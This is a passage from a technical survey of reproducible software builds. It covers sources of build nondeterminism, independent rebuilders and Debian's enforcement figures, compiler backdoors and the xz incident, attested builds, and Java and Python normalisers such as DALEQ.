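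Clearing all environment variables and setting only the necessary ones is safer. On Windows, the INCLUDE variable can determine where the compiler looks for header files, which describe code from elsewhere that a program can use. The LLVM Project Blog (2019) recommends using an option that makes Clang ignore INCLUDE and specifying the locations explicitly.

### Hash tables and memory addresses

A hash table stores each item in a slot that it computes from the item's key. A program that lists the table reads the slots in turn, so the order of the list doesn't reflect the order in which the items were added. In Perl, Rust and Python's sets, the order also changes from run to run because the computation includes a random seed. The seed is meant to stop an attacker from predicting the slots and sending many keys that land in the same one, which would slow the program down badly.

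If a build script loops over a randomly seeded hash table to write a file, the lines come out in a different order each time. The best fix is to sort the keys first. Rust programmers can instead use a table type that is always sorted. If the script is hard to change, an environment variable can set the seed to a constant for Perl and Python.

Wiedemann (2024), in *mitigating non-determinism*, considers a fixed seed safe because build inputs are trusted and because an attack would only slow the build. When an untrusted system writes the source code, only the second reason holds, so the recipient should put a time limit on builds.

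Memory addresses can also make a compiler's output vary between runs, even without a random seed. Operating systems load programs at random addresses to make attacks harder. If a compiler orders its table of functions by memory address, it may write them out in a different order on each run. Linux can switch off address randomisation for a single command, but sorting the functions by something stable, such as their names, is more robust.

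### Random identifiers

Some tools use random numbers on purpose. When GCC leaves part of its optimisation until link time, it puts random identifiers into the intermediate files so that identifiers from different files don't clash. The option -frandom-seed makes them repeatable. A contributor to GCC's *-ffat-lto-objects create unreproducible objects* (2015) warned that using the same seed for every file prevents GCC from linking a program in stages. Reproducible Builds' *Randomness* suggests using each file's name as its seed. A Debian bug report about Python 3.13 in the Mail Archive notes that GCC 8 introduced a bug that made the compiler ignore a seed of zero.

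Some programs embed random bytes for security. In April 2026 the developer kpcyrd reported Rust binaries that use them as a secret seed for their hash tables. The compiler inserts the bytes once, and package managers then send the same binary to everybody, so the seed is public. The bytes make the build unreproducible and do little to protect the people who install the binary.

Docs.rs' *const-random* describes a Rust library that inserts random constants at compile time. By default it generates a new value on every rebuild of the file, but setting the variable CONST_RANDOM_SEED makes the value repeatable. The seed must then be part of the declared environment, and whoever declares that environment can choose the seed.

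Undeclared randomness also lets whoever runs the build choose the output. They can repeat the build until a random constant matches a hidden message, just as a signer can keep signing until a signature does, and the resulting binary looks like any other.

### Parallel work, processors and profiles

Large builds run many steps at once. If two threads each compile part of a program and a third writes out the parts as they arrive, their order in the output depends on which thread finishes first. The compiler can prevent this by numbering the parts and writing them in that order. Running the whole build on a single processor core can also prevent it, but this is slower and makes some packages fail because their tests need several cores.

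The type of processor can also affect the build's output. In Wiedemann's example, the e-book program calibre resizes images during its build with a library that uses different instructions on different processors. A virtual machine can present the same virtual processor everywhere, but emulating a completely different kind of processor makes the build about ten times slower. Containers, which many projects use to package their build environment, don't hide the processor.

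Profile-guided optimisation compiles a program twice. The first version counts how often each part of the code runs on some sample tasks, and the compiler uses the counts to decide which parts to optimise most. Anything that affects the sample run, such as timing or hash table order, can change the counts. Reproducible Builds warns that the technique can therefore amplify any other source of variation. On NixOS Discourse, a forum for users of the package manager Nix, one user describes a history of tension between optimising Python this way and making it reproducible.

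A project can avoid the sample run by distributing one saved profile with the source, so that everyone compiles from the same counts. However, few reviewers would read a file of counts closely, and a producer who edits the counts can influence how the compiler arranges the binary.

### Signatures and keys

A rebuilder can't reproduce a signature inside an artifact without the producer's private key, and sharing that key would defeat its purpose. Even the key holder can't safely repeat a signature in general. Wheeler (2026), in *gpg-from-sq*, notes that with several signature methods, using the same random number to sign two different artifacts reveals the private key.

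The usual solution is to treat the signature as an input. The producer builds the artifact unsigned, signs it separately, and then runs a second build that joins the artifact and the signature. Anyone can repeat both builds without the key. F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, similarly copies existing signatures onto apps. The signer can still hide a few bits in the signature by signing repeatedly, so a cautious recipient should check the signature and then discard it.

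Some builds create new keys, and Wiedemann gives the camera library libcamera and the remote-desktop program TigerVNC as examples. Making the random numbers predictable in these builds would be dangerous, because anybody could repeat the build, obtain the same private key and sign malicious files with it. The keys have to come from outside the build or be created after installation. Arch Linux took the second approach when it released a reproducible version of its Docker image, a packaged copy of the system, in April 2026. The developers removed the package manager's keys from the image, so the package manager doesn't work until the user sets up new ones.

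### Finding the differences

A plain comparison of Ana's and Ben's archives would show only that byte 105 differs. The tool diffoscope unpacks the archives and shows that the files have different permissions, owners and dates. It also unpacks archives inside other archives and turns many binary formats into readable text before comparing them. A developer can use it to trace a difference to, say, a date in the documentation of one component.

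Diffoscope is useful only when two builds differ. If a developer builds a package twice on one computer, in the same directory and a minute apart, most of the undeclared inputs will be the same. Testers therefore vary them on purpose. The tool reprotest changes the build directory, among other things. The filesystem disorderfs varies the results of system calls, for instance by listing files in an unusual order. If it shuffled Ana's three files, two builds would still agree by chance one time in six, so a single matching pair is weak evidence that the build is deterministic.

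Such tests can also uncover errors. In August 2025 Lamb reported that a developer of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, had investigated why the files that AppArmor compiles from its rules had stopped being reproducible. AppArmor restricts what each program on a Linux computer may do. The cause was a security bug in which the permissions in force did not always match the written rules.

To repeat a particular build, a rebuilder needs a record of the original environment. Debian's build machines write a .buildinfo file for each package, which lists the versions of the packages installed during the build. The rebuilder's software reads the list, installs the same versions and runs the build again. Levsen compares these files, which Debian designed in 2014, to the "software bill of materials" that the US government now requires from its suppliers.

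A binary that contains its build path will match when it is rebuilt in the recorded directory, but not when a tester changes the directory. Debian runs both kinds of test as separate services, and since 2026 it has kept most new packages that can't be reproduced out of its next release.

### Sealed builds

Sealed build systems try to keep undeclared inputs from reaching the tools. The package managers Nix and Guix run each build in an isolated directory that contains only the declared inputs, and they normally block network access. Without network access, a build can't depend on a file that somebody later changes or removes from a server. Bazel, Google's build tool, can isolate individual steps in a similar way.

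Sealing makes old builds much easier to repeat, but it doesn't make the tools inside deterministic. The June report by Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann of ten years of Nix packages. They could reconstruct almost all the old environments and rebuild the software, but in the early years substantially fewer of the results were bit-for-bit identical. The identical share reached 93% in 2024, and they attribute part of the improvement to causes other than the package manager. Dates were again a common problem.

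Sealing the build is not enough to make GCC deterministic. Nix had declared the source, the compiler and the options, but without a fixed seed GCC still used the system's random numbers and the current time, which can change the order of symbols in its output (Rammhold 2020, *stdenv*). Rammhold gives GCC a fixed seed for each package but calls this "not a silver bullet".

### Choices that a reproducible build keeps

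Almost any program has many correct binaries. A deterministic compiler always produces the same one for a given version and set of options, but that binary is not canonical, because another version may produce a different one. If the producer may use any of five compiler versions and four optimisation levels, and each combination gives a different binary, the choice among these 20 binaries amounts to about 4.3 bits. The recipient can remove this choice by prescribing the build environment.

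Deterministic compilation doesn't restrict the choices a programmer makes in the source. The order of the methods still passes into the binary, for example, and every rebuilder will reproduce it. The random seeds in Rust binaries can return in the same way. If the programmer writes a 32-byte seed directly into the source instead of having the compiler generate it, the build is reproducible and the seed can carry a 256-bit message.

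The recipient could require the seed to be the hash of the rest of the source. The author then can't write a message directly into the seed, but can still change a comment or variable name until the hash contains the desired bits. Each additional bit doubles the expected number of attempts.

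## Independent rebuilding: how far it has come and what a match proves

A reproducible build protects users only if somebody other than the producer repeats it. Few users will, so volunteers act as rebuilders, repeating published builds on their own servers and announcing which results match.

### How a rebuilder works

Many rebuilders of Linux software run rebuilderd, a program that the developer kpcyrd started in 2019. It handles packages from Arch Linux, Debian, Fedora and Tails, and in July 2026 Reproducible Builds announced a page of results for OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. Debian's instance, reproduce.debian.net, has run since late 2024. It deals with each package that Debian distributes as follows:

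1. It fetches the published package and its .buildinfo file.
2. It creates a minimal Debian system and installs the recorded versions from an archive of old packages.
3. It builds the package from source inside that system, isolated from the rest of the machine.
4. It compares the result with the published package, bit for bit.
5. It publishes the outcome, with a diffoscope report if the two differ.

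A list of package names and versions doesn't always identify what a build used. The October 2025 report by Reproducible Builds describes how a Siemens engineer found that the archive listed some source packages several times, with the same name and version but different checksums.

Packages pass this test more easily than Debian's older one, which deliberately varies the build environment. Gevers (2026), of Debian's release team, acknowledges that some people call the newer test easy, but defends it on the grounds that users want to know whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they install.

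A mismatch can occur without an attack. In 2025, copies of the messaging app Signal from Google's Play Store stopped matching independent builds because the store had begun adding attributes to files inside the app.

### Why several rebuilders are better than one

If there is only one rebuilder, an attacker who has tampered with a published package can hide the change by compromising that rebuilder too. Levsen, calling for more volunteers, asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???" In May 2026 he counted five or six rebuilderd instances for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora.

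The tool repro-threshold, which Reproducible Builds described in June 2026, makes a Debian system install a package only if at least m of n chosen rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. An attacker must control m rebuilders to get a tampered package past this rule. They can block an update, which might be an urgent security fix, by silencing n − m + 1 rebuilders. If n = 3 and m = 2, either attack requires two rebuilders. If m = 3, tampering requires all three, but a single broken server stops every update.

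Adding rebuilders doesn't help against a problem they all share. They all recreate the recorded environment, so they normally run the same compiler binary. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues add in *Attestable Builds* (2025) that users can't easily check whether the rebuilders' machines share a weakness, such as backdoored processor firmware.

*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system through which Nix users can contribute results from their own computers. After each local build, a small program records the hashes of the build recipe and the outputs, signs the record with the builder's key and sends it to a shared server. An experimental version has collected more than 150,000 reports. Malka and Engelen regard the single server as a limitation. It shouldn't be able to forge reports, because builders sign them, but it could omit some.

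### Debian's rule and figures

Debian has recommended since 2017 that packages build reproducibly, and in May 2026 it began to enforce this for some of them. New versions of packages first enter a branch called unstable. Once they pass certain checks, a program moves them to the testing branch, which eventually becomes the next release. According to Debian's *bits from the release team*, that program now blocks new packages that the rebuilding service can't reproduce. It also blocks updates that would make a reproducible package in testing unreproducible.

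Maintainers can request exceptions, and the team can ignore results for particular processor types. Unreproducible packages that were already in testing can stay for now. Levsen has asked whether Debian should aim for zero unreproducible packages in the release after next. He calls reaching 100% "a political decision and nothing technical".

His figures are from 9 May 2026, when the rule had just taken effect. In the coming release, forky, 97.2% of packages for amd64, the processor type in most PCs, matched, and 512 source packages had failures. Among packages that don't depend on the processor type, 98.3% matched. Five days later, Sibaud (2026), in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*, gave a slightly newer count for these packages, with 23,371 matches and 414 failures.

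Security updates for the current stable release did much worse, at 82.7% on amd64, although only 15 source packages accounted for the failures. These are the updates that users are under most pressure to install quickly.

The remaining failures have a larger effect on anyone who wants to install only reproduced software. The demonstration of repro-threshold refuses a package unless all its dependencies have matched too. If 97.2% of packages matched and failures were random, a program with 50 dependencies would pass about 23% of the time (0.972⁵¹ ≈ 0.23). In practice, the most basic packages fail less often. In June 2026, kpcyrd reported that a minimal container image of Debian unstable had become 100% reproducible. On a fuller system that Levsen used as an example, 60 of 2,268 packages had not been reproduced.

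Software from outside the Linux distributions is much further behind. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that the main index of Python packages has no defined way to do reproducible builds. The February 2026 report by Reproducible Builds summarises a study by Oreofe Solarin of 2,000 GitHub repositories that contain a Dockerfile, a recipe for packaging a program with its environment. Only 56% of the Dockerfiles produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible without changes. After Solarin changed the build configuration, 78.7% of the working Dockerfiles still didn't build reproducibly.

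### Checking old software

A package that matched when it was new may be impossible to check a few years later. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, measured this for 18,904 Android app versions, published between September 2018 and February 2026, that F-Droid had once confirmed as bit-for-bit reproducible. F-Droid doesn't record which version of its build server it used for each app, so they inferred the version from the publication date and recreated four generations of the server.

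They could still build 15,831 of the versions, or 83.7%. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Android builds usually download libraries from other people's servers, and those files can disappear. In another 10% of the failures, the app's own source code was gone. Of the apps that built, 94% were still identical to the published version, so about 79% of the original set could still be verified. Some of the builds that no longer matched had picked up a different version of a library, and some had used a Java compiler that inserted extra methods.

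The figures cover only apps that had once passed. F-Droid had recorded a further 16,263 versions as not reproducible and had no result for many others. Nanni and colleagues also put more work into restoring old environments than an ordinary user would.

The checking software can also cause failures. F-Droid appears to have retested its whole catalogue in 2021, and every app from before 2018 failed, including many that had passed earlier. Nanni and colleagues suspect that an update to the testing tools caused some of these failures.

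Nix is far better at rebuilding old packages. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 17 snapshots of the Nix package collection from 2017 to 2023, and between 99.68% and 99.95% of the packages in each snapshot still built. Nanni and colleagues think this is probably because Nix keeps a much more complete description of the build environment.

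Rebuilders who expect to be asked about old binaries should therefore keep copies of all the inputs. If they can't, they can check each package when it comes out and keep the signed result.

### What a match rules out

If an independent rebuild matches the published binary, that binary is what the recorded tools produce from the published source, and nobody changed it on the build server or on the way to the user.

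Attackers do tamper at that stage. In 2020 intruders on a build server at the software company SolarWinds replaced a source file during the build, and the company shipped the altered product to many customers in industry and government. Reviewing the source repository would have revealed nothing, because it never changed. A rebuild on a clean machine would have produced a different binary, but the product was closed source, so only the company or someone it gave the code to could have rebuilt it.

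A match does not show that the source is harmless, however, or that the compiler is.

### Compromised compilers

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the compiler problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program, and also recognises its own source code and inserts both changes again. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The source of the compiler and of the login program is now clean, but every new compiler built with the altered one contains both changes. All rebuilders who use that compiler get the same compromised login program, so their results match.

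Attackers have used compilers to insert malicious code. In a talk reported by the Linux news site LWN, Cascadian gave the example of XcodeGhost, malware that in 2015 used a backdoored compiler to add such code to some 4,000 apps in Apple's App Store.

David A. Wheeler's defence against Thompson's attack, diverse double-compiling, uses the suspect compiler binary A, its source code s, and a second compiler T. First, T compiles s to produce a new compiler, B. B's machine instructions differ from A's because T and A translate code differently, but B should behave as s specifies. Then B compiles s to produce C.

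If A is a faithful compilation of s and its makers built it by compiling s with A itself, then A and B are the same program in different machine code. Given the same input they must produce the same output, so C is identical to A, bit for bit. If A contains a trap that isn't in s, C won't contain it and won't match A.

T can be slow and produce inefficient code, as long as it doesn't contain a trap triggered by s. The test also requires the compiler to be deterministic. If A wrote a timestamp or random identifier into its output, C would differ from A even with no attack. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so someone still has to read s.

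Hugenroth and colleagues note that the method leaves open where to get a trustworthy T and a trustworthy machine to run it on. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to avoid needing an existing compiler by starting from a tiny binary. Malka (2025) reports in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that Guix developers have reduced this binary to 357 bytes, which a person can check by hand. It helps build a simple assembler, which helps build a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. The current route passes through very old software, such as GCC 2.95.3, and somebody has to trust the source code of each step.

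### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 a Microsoft developer, Andres Freund, investigated why remote logins on some of his Debian machines took half a second longer than they should. He found a backdoor in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years gaining its maintainer's trust. On Debian and Fedora, the program that accepts remote logins indirectly loads a library from xz, and the backdoor let the holder of a particular key run commands on the machine.

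The attacker had hidden the malicious code in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. It did nothing when built from there, because the script that unpacked it was only in the release tarball, the archive of source code that Jia Tan prepared and signed for each version. Many distributions build from such tarballs, partly because the tarballs include ready-made configuration scripts. Anyone who rebuilt Debian's package from the same tarball would have obtained the same backdoored library, so the builds would have matched.

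Legitimate tarballs often differ from the repository, so a difference between the two does not prove tampering. Malka proposes building the software from both and comparing the binaries, which should be identical if the extra files in the tarball are harmless. This works only if the software is reproducible. Malka tested xz in 17 snapshots of Nix from 2017 to 2023 and found it reproducible in all of them.

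Malka then tried the method on the backdoored version in NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix. The two builds matched because the attacker's script installs the backdoor only in certain environments, and NixOS isn't one of them. After Malka set the variable that the script looks for, the library built from the tarball contained a function known to belong to the backdoor and was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one built from the repository. The method therefore detects only changes that affect the build being tested, so each distribution has to run it itself. It would also have missed the attack if Jia Tan had put the unpacking script in the repository, though other contributors would then have had a chance to see it.

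A more direct approach is to make the tarball itself reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL has done. This depends on each program's developers. In December 2025 the Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum announced orig-check, a service that, according to Reproducible Builds, tries to regenerate the tarballs Debian receives from other projects.

### How many attacks would rebuilding have stopped?

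The maintainer of Rust in openSUSE argued in a 2024 blog post that reproducible builds do nothing for supply-chain security and are expensive. The maintainer reviewed a public list of 78 attacks on software suppliers and found only three, about 4%, that reproducible builds might have detected, and argued that simpler measures, such as better protection of signing keys, would also have worked in all three. In 30 of the 78 attacks, the attackers inserted malicious code into the source.

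The post also cites the security researcher Tavis Ormandy's argument that a user has to build a trustworthy copy of a binary to check it, and could simply run that copy instead.

Ormandy's argument holds for people who rebuild their own software, but hardly anyone does. *I suggest writing a longer paper on "why reproducible builds"*, a mailing-list message, says it is unreasonable to expect everybody to recompile and presents reproducible builds as a way to detect subverted builds without that. A handful of rebuilders can check a package for millions of users. In *You don't need reproducible builds* (2020), Linderud, an Arch Linux developer, adds that Ormandy has in mind a company that supplies both the source and the binary. Linux distributions mostly package other people's software, so a rebuilder can get the source from its authors instead of the distributor.

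The count of 78 attacks is harder to dismiss, though it is probably too low. The post lists SolarWinds among the attacks that rebuilding would have missed, on the grounds that a compromised build machine would reproduce the same compromised binary. This is true only if the rebuild also runs on a compromised machine. Tampering on a build server is also hard to notice, so a list of known attacks may undercount it. But no number of rebuilders would have caught the 30 source attacks, and rebuilding doesn't help with accidental security flaws either.

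The post estimates that repeated builds need two to three times the electricity and also take developers' time. Some of this work has other benefits. Levsen counts 47,362 bugs in twelve years of the Debian effort, many of them in packages that no longer compiled. Cannon points out that recording the tools used in each build helps to find software made with a tool later found to be compromised, even when the rebuilt bits don't match.

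### Attested builds

Rebuilding is impractical for some software. The source may be secret, or the build may include signatures that nobody else can repeat. For such cases, Hugenroth and colleagues propose attested builds, which run once, inside protected hardware that certifies what happened.

Some recent processors and cloud servers can run a virtual machine in an enclave, an area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also sign a statement about which system image it started there. In Hugenroth and colleagues' design, the build service starts a fresh enclave from a public image. A small supervising program in the enclave creates a sandbox, which downloads the source code and reports its hash. The supervisor accepts this hash only once, before any of the project's own code runs. The sandbox then builds the project and reports the hash of the binary. The hardware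 signs a statement that covers the image, the source hash and the binary hash, and the service publishes it in a public log that nobody can edit unnoticed. A user compares the hash of the downloaded file with the binary hash in the statement.

The sandbox is necessary because the hardware certifies only what the enclave contained when it started. A build can run any code, so without the sandbox a malicious build script could change the recorded source hash.

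Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and used it to compile the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five packages that Debian had not managed to reproduce, all without changing the source code. Starting the enclave took 42 seconds. The full set of test builds took 94 minutes instead of 82, and 134 minutes with a stricter sandbox.

Users have to trust the hardware maker, as well as the public image and the compilers in it. Researchers have broken the protection in AMD's enclaves, including the part that stops outsiders from altering a running program. Hugenroth and colleagues know of no successful attack on Amazon's enclaves but concede that researchers have had less access to them. The signed statement includes the firmware version, so once a flaw is discovered, users can reject binaries from machines that have it.

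An attested build also doesn't have to be deterministic. This is convenient for developers, but whoever runs the build can again hide a message in the output by repeating the build until a result carries the message, then publishing only that result with its valid statement.

Reproducible and attested builds work well together. If enclaves on hardware from Intel, AMD and Arm each run the same reproducible build and get the same binary, an attacker would have to compromise all three to pass off a tampered binary. Users are therefore safe if any one of the three manufacturers is trustworthy, and they don't have to decide which.

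Ron and Monperrus propose using cryptographic proofs instead of trusted hardware, according to the February 2026 report by Reproducible Builds. They run the compiler in a special virtual machine that outputs the binary along with a proof that the claimed compiler produced it from the claimed source. The user then doesn't have to trust a rebuilder or a chip maker, but Hugenroth and colleagues describe the cryptography behind such proofs as heavy and slow.

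## Normalising builds before comparing them

When a rebuild doesn't match the published file, the cause is usually harmless, such as a date or a newer compiler, but somebody has to find it. Some rebuilders avoid most of this work by running both files through a normaliser, norm. They count builds A and B as equivalent if norm(A) = norm(B), even if their bits differ.

Python packages show why normalising is attractive. Most Python software comes as a wheel, an archive that contains the program and some descriptive files. The file WHEEL names the tool that packed the archive, for example setuptools 75.6.0, and the file RECORD lists a hash of every other file. If a rebuilder uses a different version of setuptools, a few characters in WHEEL change, which changes its hash in RECORD and the hash of the whole archive, although the program is the same. A normaliser that deletes the tool's name and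 the RECORD file gives the same output for both wheels.

Checking whether normalised outputs are identical always gives an equivalence relation, unlike a limit on the number of differing bytes. Nobody runs the normalised output, so it can be a list of the program's relevant properties instead of a working program.

### Java builds that don't match

Google, Oracle and Red Hat publish their own builds of open-source Java libraries, made on servers they have secured. They mostly don't try to reproduce the developers' files bit for bit. Dietrich and colleagues compared 14,156 pairs of builds drawn from these companies and the developers, after checking that both builds in each pair came from equivalent source code. In 3,750 pairs (26.5%), at least one compiled class (the basic unit of a Java program) differed. With some of the looser comparisons they tried, the share fell to 13.65%.

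They also give a security reason for tolerating differences. A rebuild with another compiler can expose a backdoor that the original compiler inserted. But two uncompromised compilers translate the same source differently, so the backdoor is noticeable only if the comparison ignores those differences.

Sharma and colleagues measured how many unreproducible Java builds canonicalization can recover. They used data from Reproducible Central, a project that rebuilds Java releases and checks the results, and sorted the reasons for mismatches into six groups. They then tried normalisers at two levels:

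- **The archive.** Java programs come in jar files, which are zip archives. According to Reproducible Builds' *JVM*, the standard compiler's output is reproducible, but packing it into a jar usually isn't, mainly because of the files' timestamps. Google's tool OSS-Rebuild fixes the order of the files, their dates and permissions, and the compression settings.
- **The compiled code.** The tool jNorm translates classes into a simpler language and removes known differences between compiler versions.

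Sharma and colleagues' tool, Chains-Rebuild, raised the share of 12,283 unreproducible artifacts that could be made to match from 9.48% (about 1,160) to 26.89% (about 3,300).

### DALEQ

JNorm's makers designed it to find similar code, a task in which overlooking a small difference does little harm. A security check needs stricter rules, and engineers need to see why a tool has accepted a pair. Dietrich and Hassanshahi (2025), in *DALEQ*, present a tool that compares two versions of a Java class as follows:

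1. It turns each version into a database of facts, such as "instruction 12 of this method loads variable 3", and gives each fact an identifier. This step already drops line numbers and renames the labels that mark jump targets.
2. It applies rules written in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from the facts in a database. By default, a rule copies each fact into a second database. Special rules can block the copy and put a different fact in its place.
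3. It deletes the identifiers and the instructions' position numbers and writes out the remaining facts in order as text.
4. It compares the two texts. If they are identical, the classes are equivalent.

Every Java class carries a version number that depends on the compiler's settings. One of DALEQ's rules replaces this number with 0. If the original fact was F42, the new fact's identifier is R_REMOVE_BYTECODE_VERSION[F42], which names the rule and the fact it used. When several rules apply in turn, the identifiers nest, forming a tree that an engineer can follow from the result back to the original class. When two classes are not equivalent, an ordinary text comparison shows where they differ.

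Dietrich and Hassanshahi tested DALEQ on classes from Maven Central, the main public repository for Java, and on the same classes rebuilt by Oracle and Google. They compared it with jNorm and javap, Java's standard tool for displaying compiled code. Each percentage is the share of the differing classes that a tool found equivalent.

| Rebuilt by | Classes that differed | javap | jNorm | DALEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
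| Oracle | 2,158 of 135,425 | 45.2% | 65.1% | 85.9% |
| Google | 33,470 of 130,265 | 35.1% | 80.9% | 90.8% |

DALEQ left 3,384 pairs for people to inspect. In 152 of them, a constant in the code had changed. Some of these constants were just paths from the build machine, but a changed path can also open a security hole, so Dietrich and Hassanshahi want engineers to look at such cases. Processing a class took 1.7 seconds on average, which comes to less than 23 minutes for a library of about 2,000 classes if a fifth of them differ.

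A high acceptance rate isn't always a merit, because a tool can accept a pair by ignoring a real difference. JNorm accepted 523 of the pairs that DALEQ rejected. In 385 of these pairs, one version lacked a method's signature attribute, which describes the method's types and can be read by a program while it runs. JNorm's simpler language sometimes leaves this information out.

### When a rule is sound

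A normalising rule is sound if any two builds it makes equal behave the same. To justify a rule, its author has to consider everything that could detect the difference it removes, and show either that nothing does or that the rule applies only where the difference doesn't affect behaviour.

DALEQ's rule for null checks takes the second approach. Before some operations, a Java program must stop with an error if an object is missing ("null"). Older compilers check this by calling getClass, and newer ones call requireNonNull. Both calls fail on null, but otherwise getClass returns the object's type and requireNonNull returns the object itself, so swapping them could break a program that uses the result.

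Java instructions work on a stack of values. For these checks, compilers generate code that duplicates the object on top of the stack, makes a call that replaces the copy with a result, and discards that result. The stack ends up as it began whichever call the code uses. DALEQ's rule therefore replaces getClass only if a duplicate instruction comes immediately before it and a discard instruction immediately after.

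Setting the timestamp of every file in a jar to the same value is a sound normalisation rule for ordinary programs, because Java finds classes by name and runs their contents regardless of the timestamps. The rule can be unsound if a program opens its own jar and reads the dates.

Suppose a trial version of a program stores its build date in a field, BUILD_DATE, and stops working 90 days after that date. A normalisation rule that ignores this timestamp is unsound because the program reads it at run time. An attacker could change the date so that the program stops working today, and the normaliser would report that the altered build is equivalent to the original.

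More serious cases involve annotations, which are labels that programmers attach to code. Web frameworks such as Spring and Micronaut read them to decide which methods outsiders can call over the internet. If an attacker adds such a label to a method that exports customer records, the method's instructions stay the same, but anyone might now be able to run it. DALEQ therefore keeps annotations, although this causes rejections over small differences in labels that help tools check for nulls. Dietrich and Hassanshahi also mention a case from earlier work in which the javap-based comparison accepted two classes with different values for a constant.

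Between these extremes are rules that Dietrich and Hassanshahi call "soundy". A soundy rule can equate classes that behave differently, but only a program that uses reflection (Java's means of inspecting its own code) or a similar feature can expose the difference. Two of DALEQ's six rule sets are soundy. One ignores whether the compiler has marked certain unnamed classes as "final" (not extendable by other classes). Dietrich and Hassanshahi think it highly unlikely that an attacker could exploit either set. Each set is in a separate file, so users who need strict soundness can remove the soundy ones.

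They rejected two of jNorm's rules altogether. One deletes compiler-generated methods, which are part of what the program does. The other changes how a program calls certain methods on buffers, which can alter the behaviour of other programs that use the class.

The rule that ignores version numbers also needs a caveat, although Dietrich and Hassanshahi don't list it as soundy. An older Java system won't load a class with a newer version number, so two classes that DALEQ equates may behave the same wherever both run, but one of them may not load on some users' machines.

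### Python packages

In *No Snake Oil*, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to Python. They took 12,180 releases of popular packages from PyPI, the main index of Python software, and set aside 1,731 that contain compiled components. They tried to rebuild the other 10,449 with two tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS-Rebuild.

| | Macaron | OSS-Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
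| Rebuilt | 7,106 | 5,908 |
| Byte-identical to the published wheel | 1,092 (15.4% of rebuilds) | 1,131 (19.1% of rebuilds) |
| Built from equivalent source | 5,960 | 5,541 |
| Equivalent after normalisation | 3,588 (60.2% of those with equivalent source) | 4,374 (78.9% of those with equivalent source) |

The last percentages have a smaller denominator than the byte-identical ones, so the two can't be compared directly. Byte-for-byte matching confirmed about 10% of all 10,449 releases with Macaron and 11% with OSS-Rebuild, and normalisation raised these shares to 34% and 42%. Most releases remained unconfirmed, often because the tools couldn't rebuild them. Macaron's most common problem was failing to find a source repository.

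A normaliser can't correct for a build from the wrong source. For version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, Macaron relied on a signed record of the release, which pointed to the commit that had started the release process. A later commit had changed the version number, so Macaron built version 1.5.1 without any error. Its developers have since fixed this. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues check the source separately by comparing the Python files in the repository with those in the published wheel, ignoring comments and layout.

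Their normaliser, daleq4py, works like DALEQ but concentrates on the descriptive files, where most of the differences were. It ignores the packing tool's name only if the tool is on a list of well-known ones, so an unknown tool still causes a mismatch. It can safely ignore RECORD because it computes the file hashes itself. Other rules allow for a change in where licence files belong and for different ways of writing the same list of dependencies. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues expect that further rules would raise the acceptance rate.

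An attacker could exploit the normaliser to make a malicious wheel look like a harmless one. Daleq4py stores the hashes it computes as properties whose names begin with @, next to the properties it reads from the wheel, so the attacker could write a property with such a name into a descriptive file. The tool therefore renames any such property it finds in a wheel and issues a warning.

Daleq4py is weaker on comments, which it ignores in Python files. Comments normally have no effect, but a Python program can read its own source file. A dishonest author could write a program that runs whatever a particular comment contains, then put a harmless comment in the repository and a harmful one in the published wheel. Both the source check and the final comparison would accept this. A reviewer could still notice the code that reads the comment, since it is in the repository.

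### Identical or equivalent?

A user who compares two files bit by bit has to trust only a hash program, which is easy to check against another one. A user of DALEQ also has to trust the library that reads Java classes, the Datalog engine and every rule. DALEQ loads rules from third parties too, and one careless rule can hide a harmful difference.

The recorded derivations only partly help with this. They show which rules the tool applied, but not that the rules are right, and they omit some of the conditions the tool tested. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues base their claim of soundness on careful review, not a machine-checked proof. The search for duplicate theorems in Lean had a stronger safeguard, since Lean's kernel checked a proof for every match.

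Normalisation can also reduce how much users have to trust any one packing tool. If a rebuilder packs a wheel with a different tool and the two wheels match after normalisation, the original tool can't have added anything that survives normalisation.

Investigating every Python rebuild that isn't identical to the original would mean an alarm for about four in five rebuilds. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues argue that engineers who get so many false alarms stop reading them and then miss a real attack. By this argument, a looser comparison is safer if engineers act on its alarms.

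Supporters of bit-for-bit identity can answer that builders should fix the causes of differences instead of normalising the output. Debian has done so for more than 97% of its packages on ordinary PCs. Small differences can also come from real bugs, as they did in the files that AppArmor compiled from its security rules. A normaliser that removed those differences would have hidden the bug.

The Reproducible Builds project wants independent parties to be able to agree on whether somebody has tampered with a build. If their files are identical, each party only has to publish a hash. They can also publish hashes of normalised output, but then they all need the same version of the same normaliser, with the same rules, just as people who compare canonical graphs have to agree on a labelling program. Adding one rule can alter the output for unchanged files, and then everyone has to recompute the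 old hashes.

A normalised comparison also leaves the ignored details in the published file. Jars record times in steps of two seconds, so the times in a jar with 100 files can carry about 1,540 bits even if they all fall within one day, and a comparison that ignores timestamps will accept every combination. To stop the publisher from choosing the times, the recipient has to either rewrite them before using the file or install the rebuilder's copy, in which case the rebuilder chooses them.

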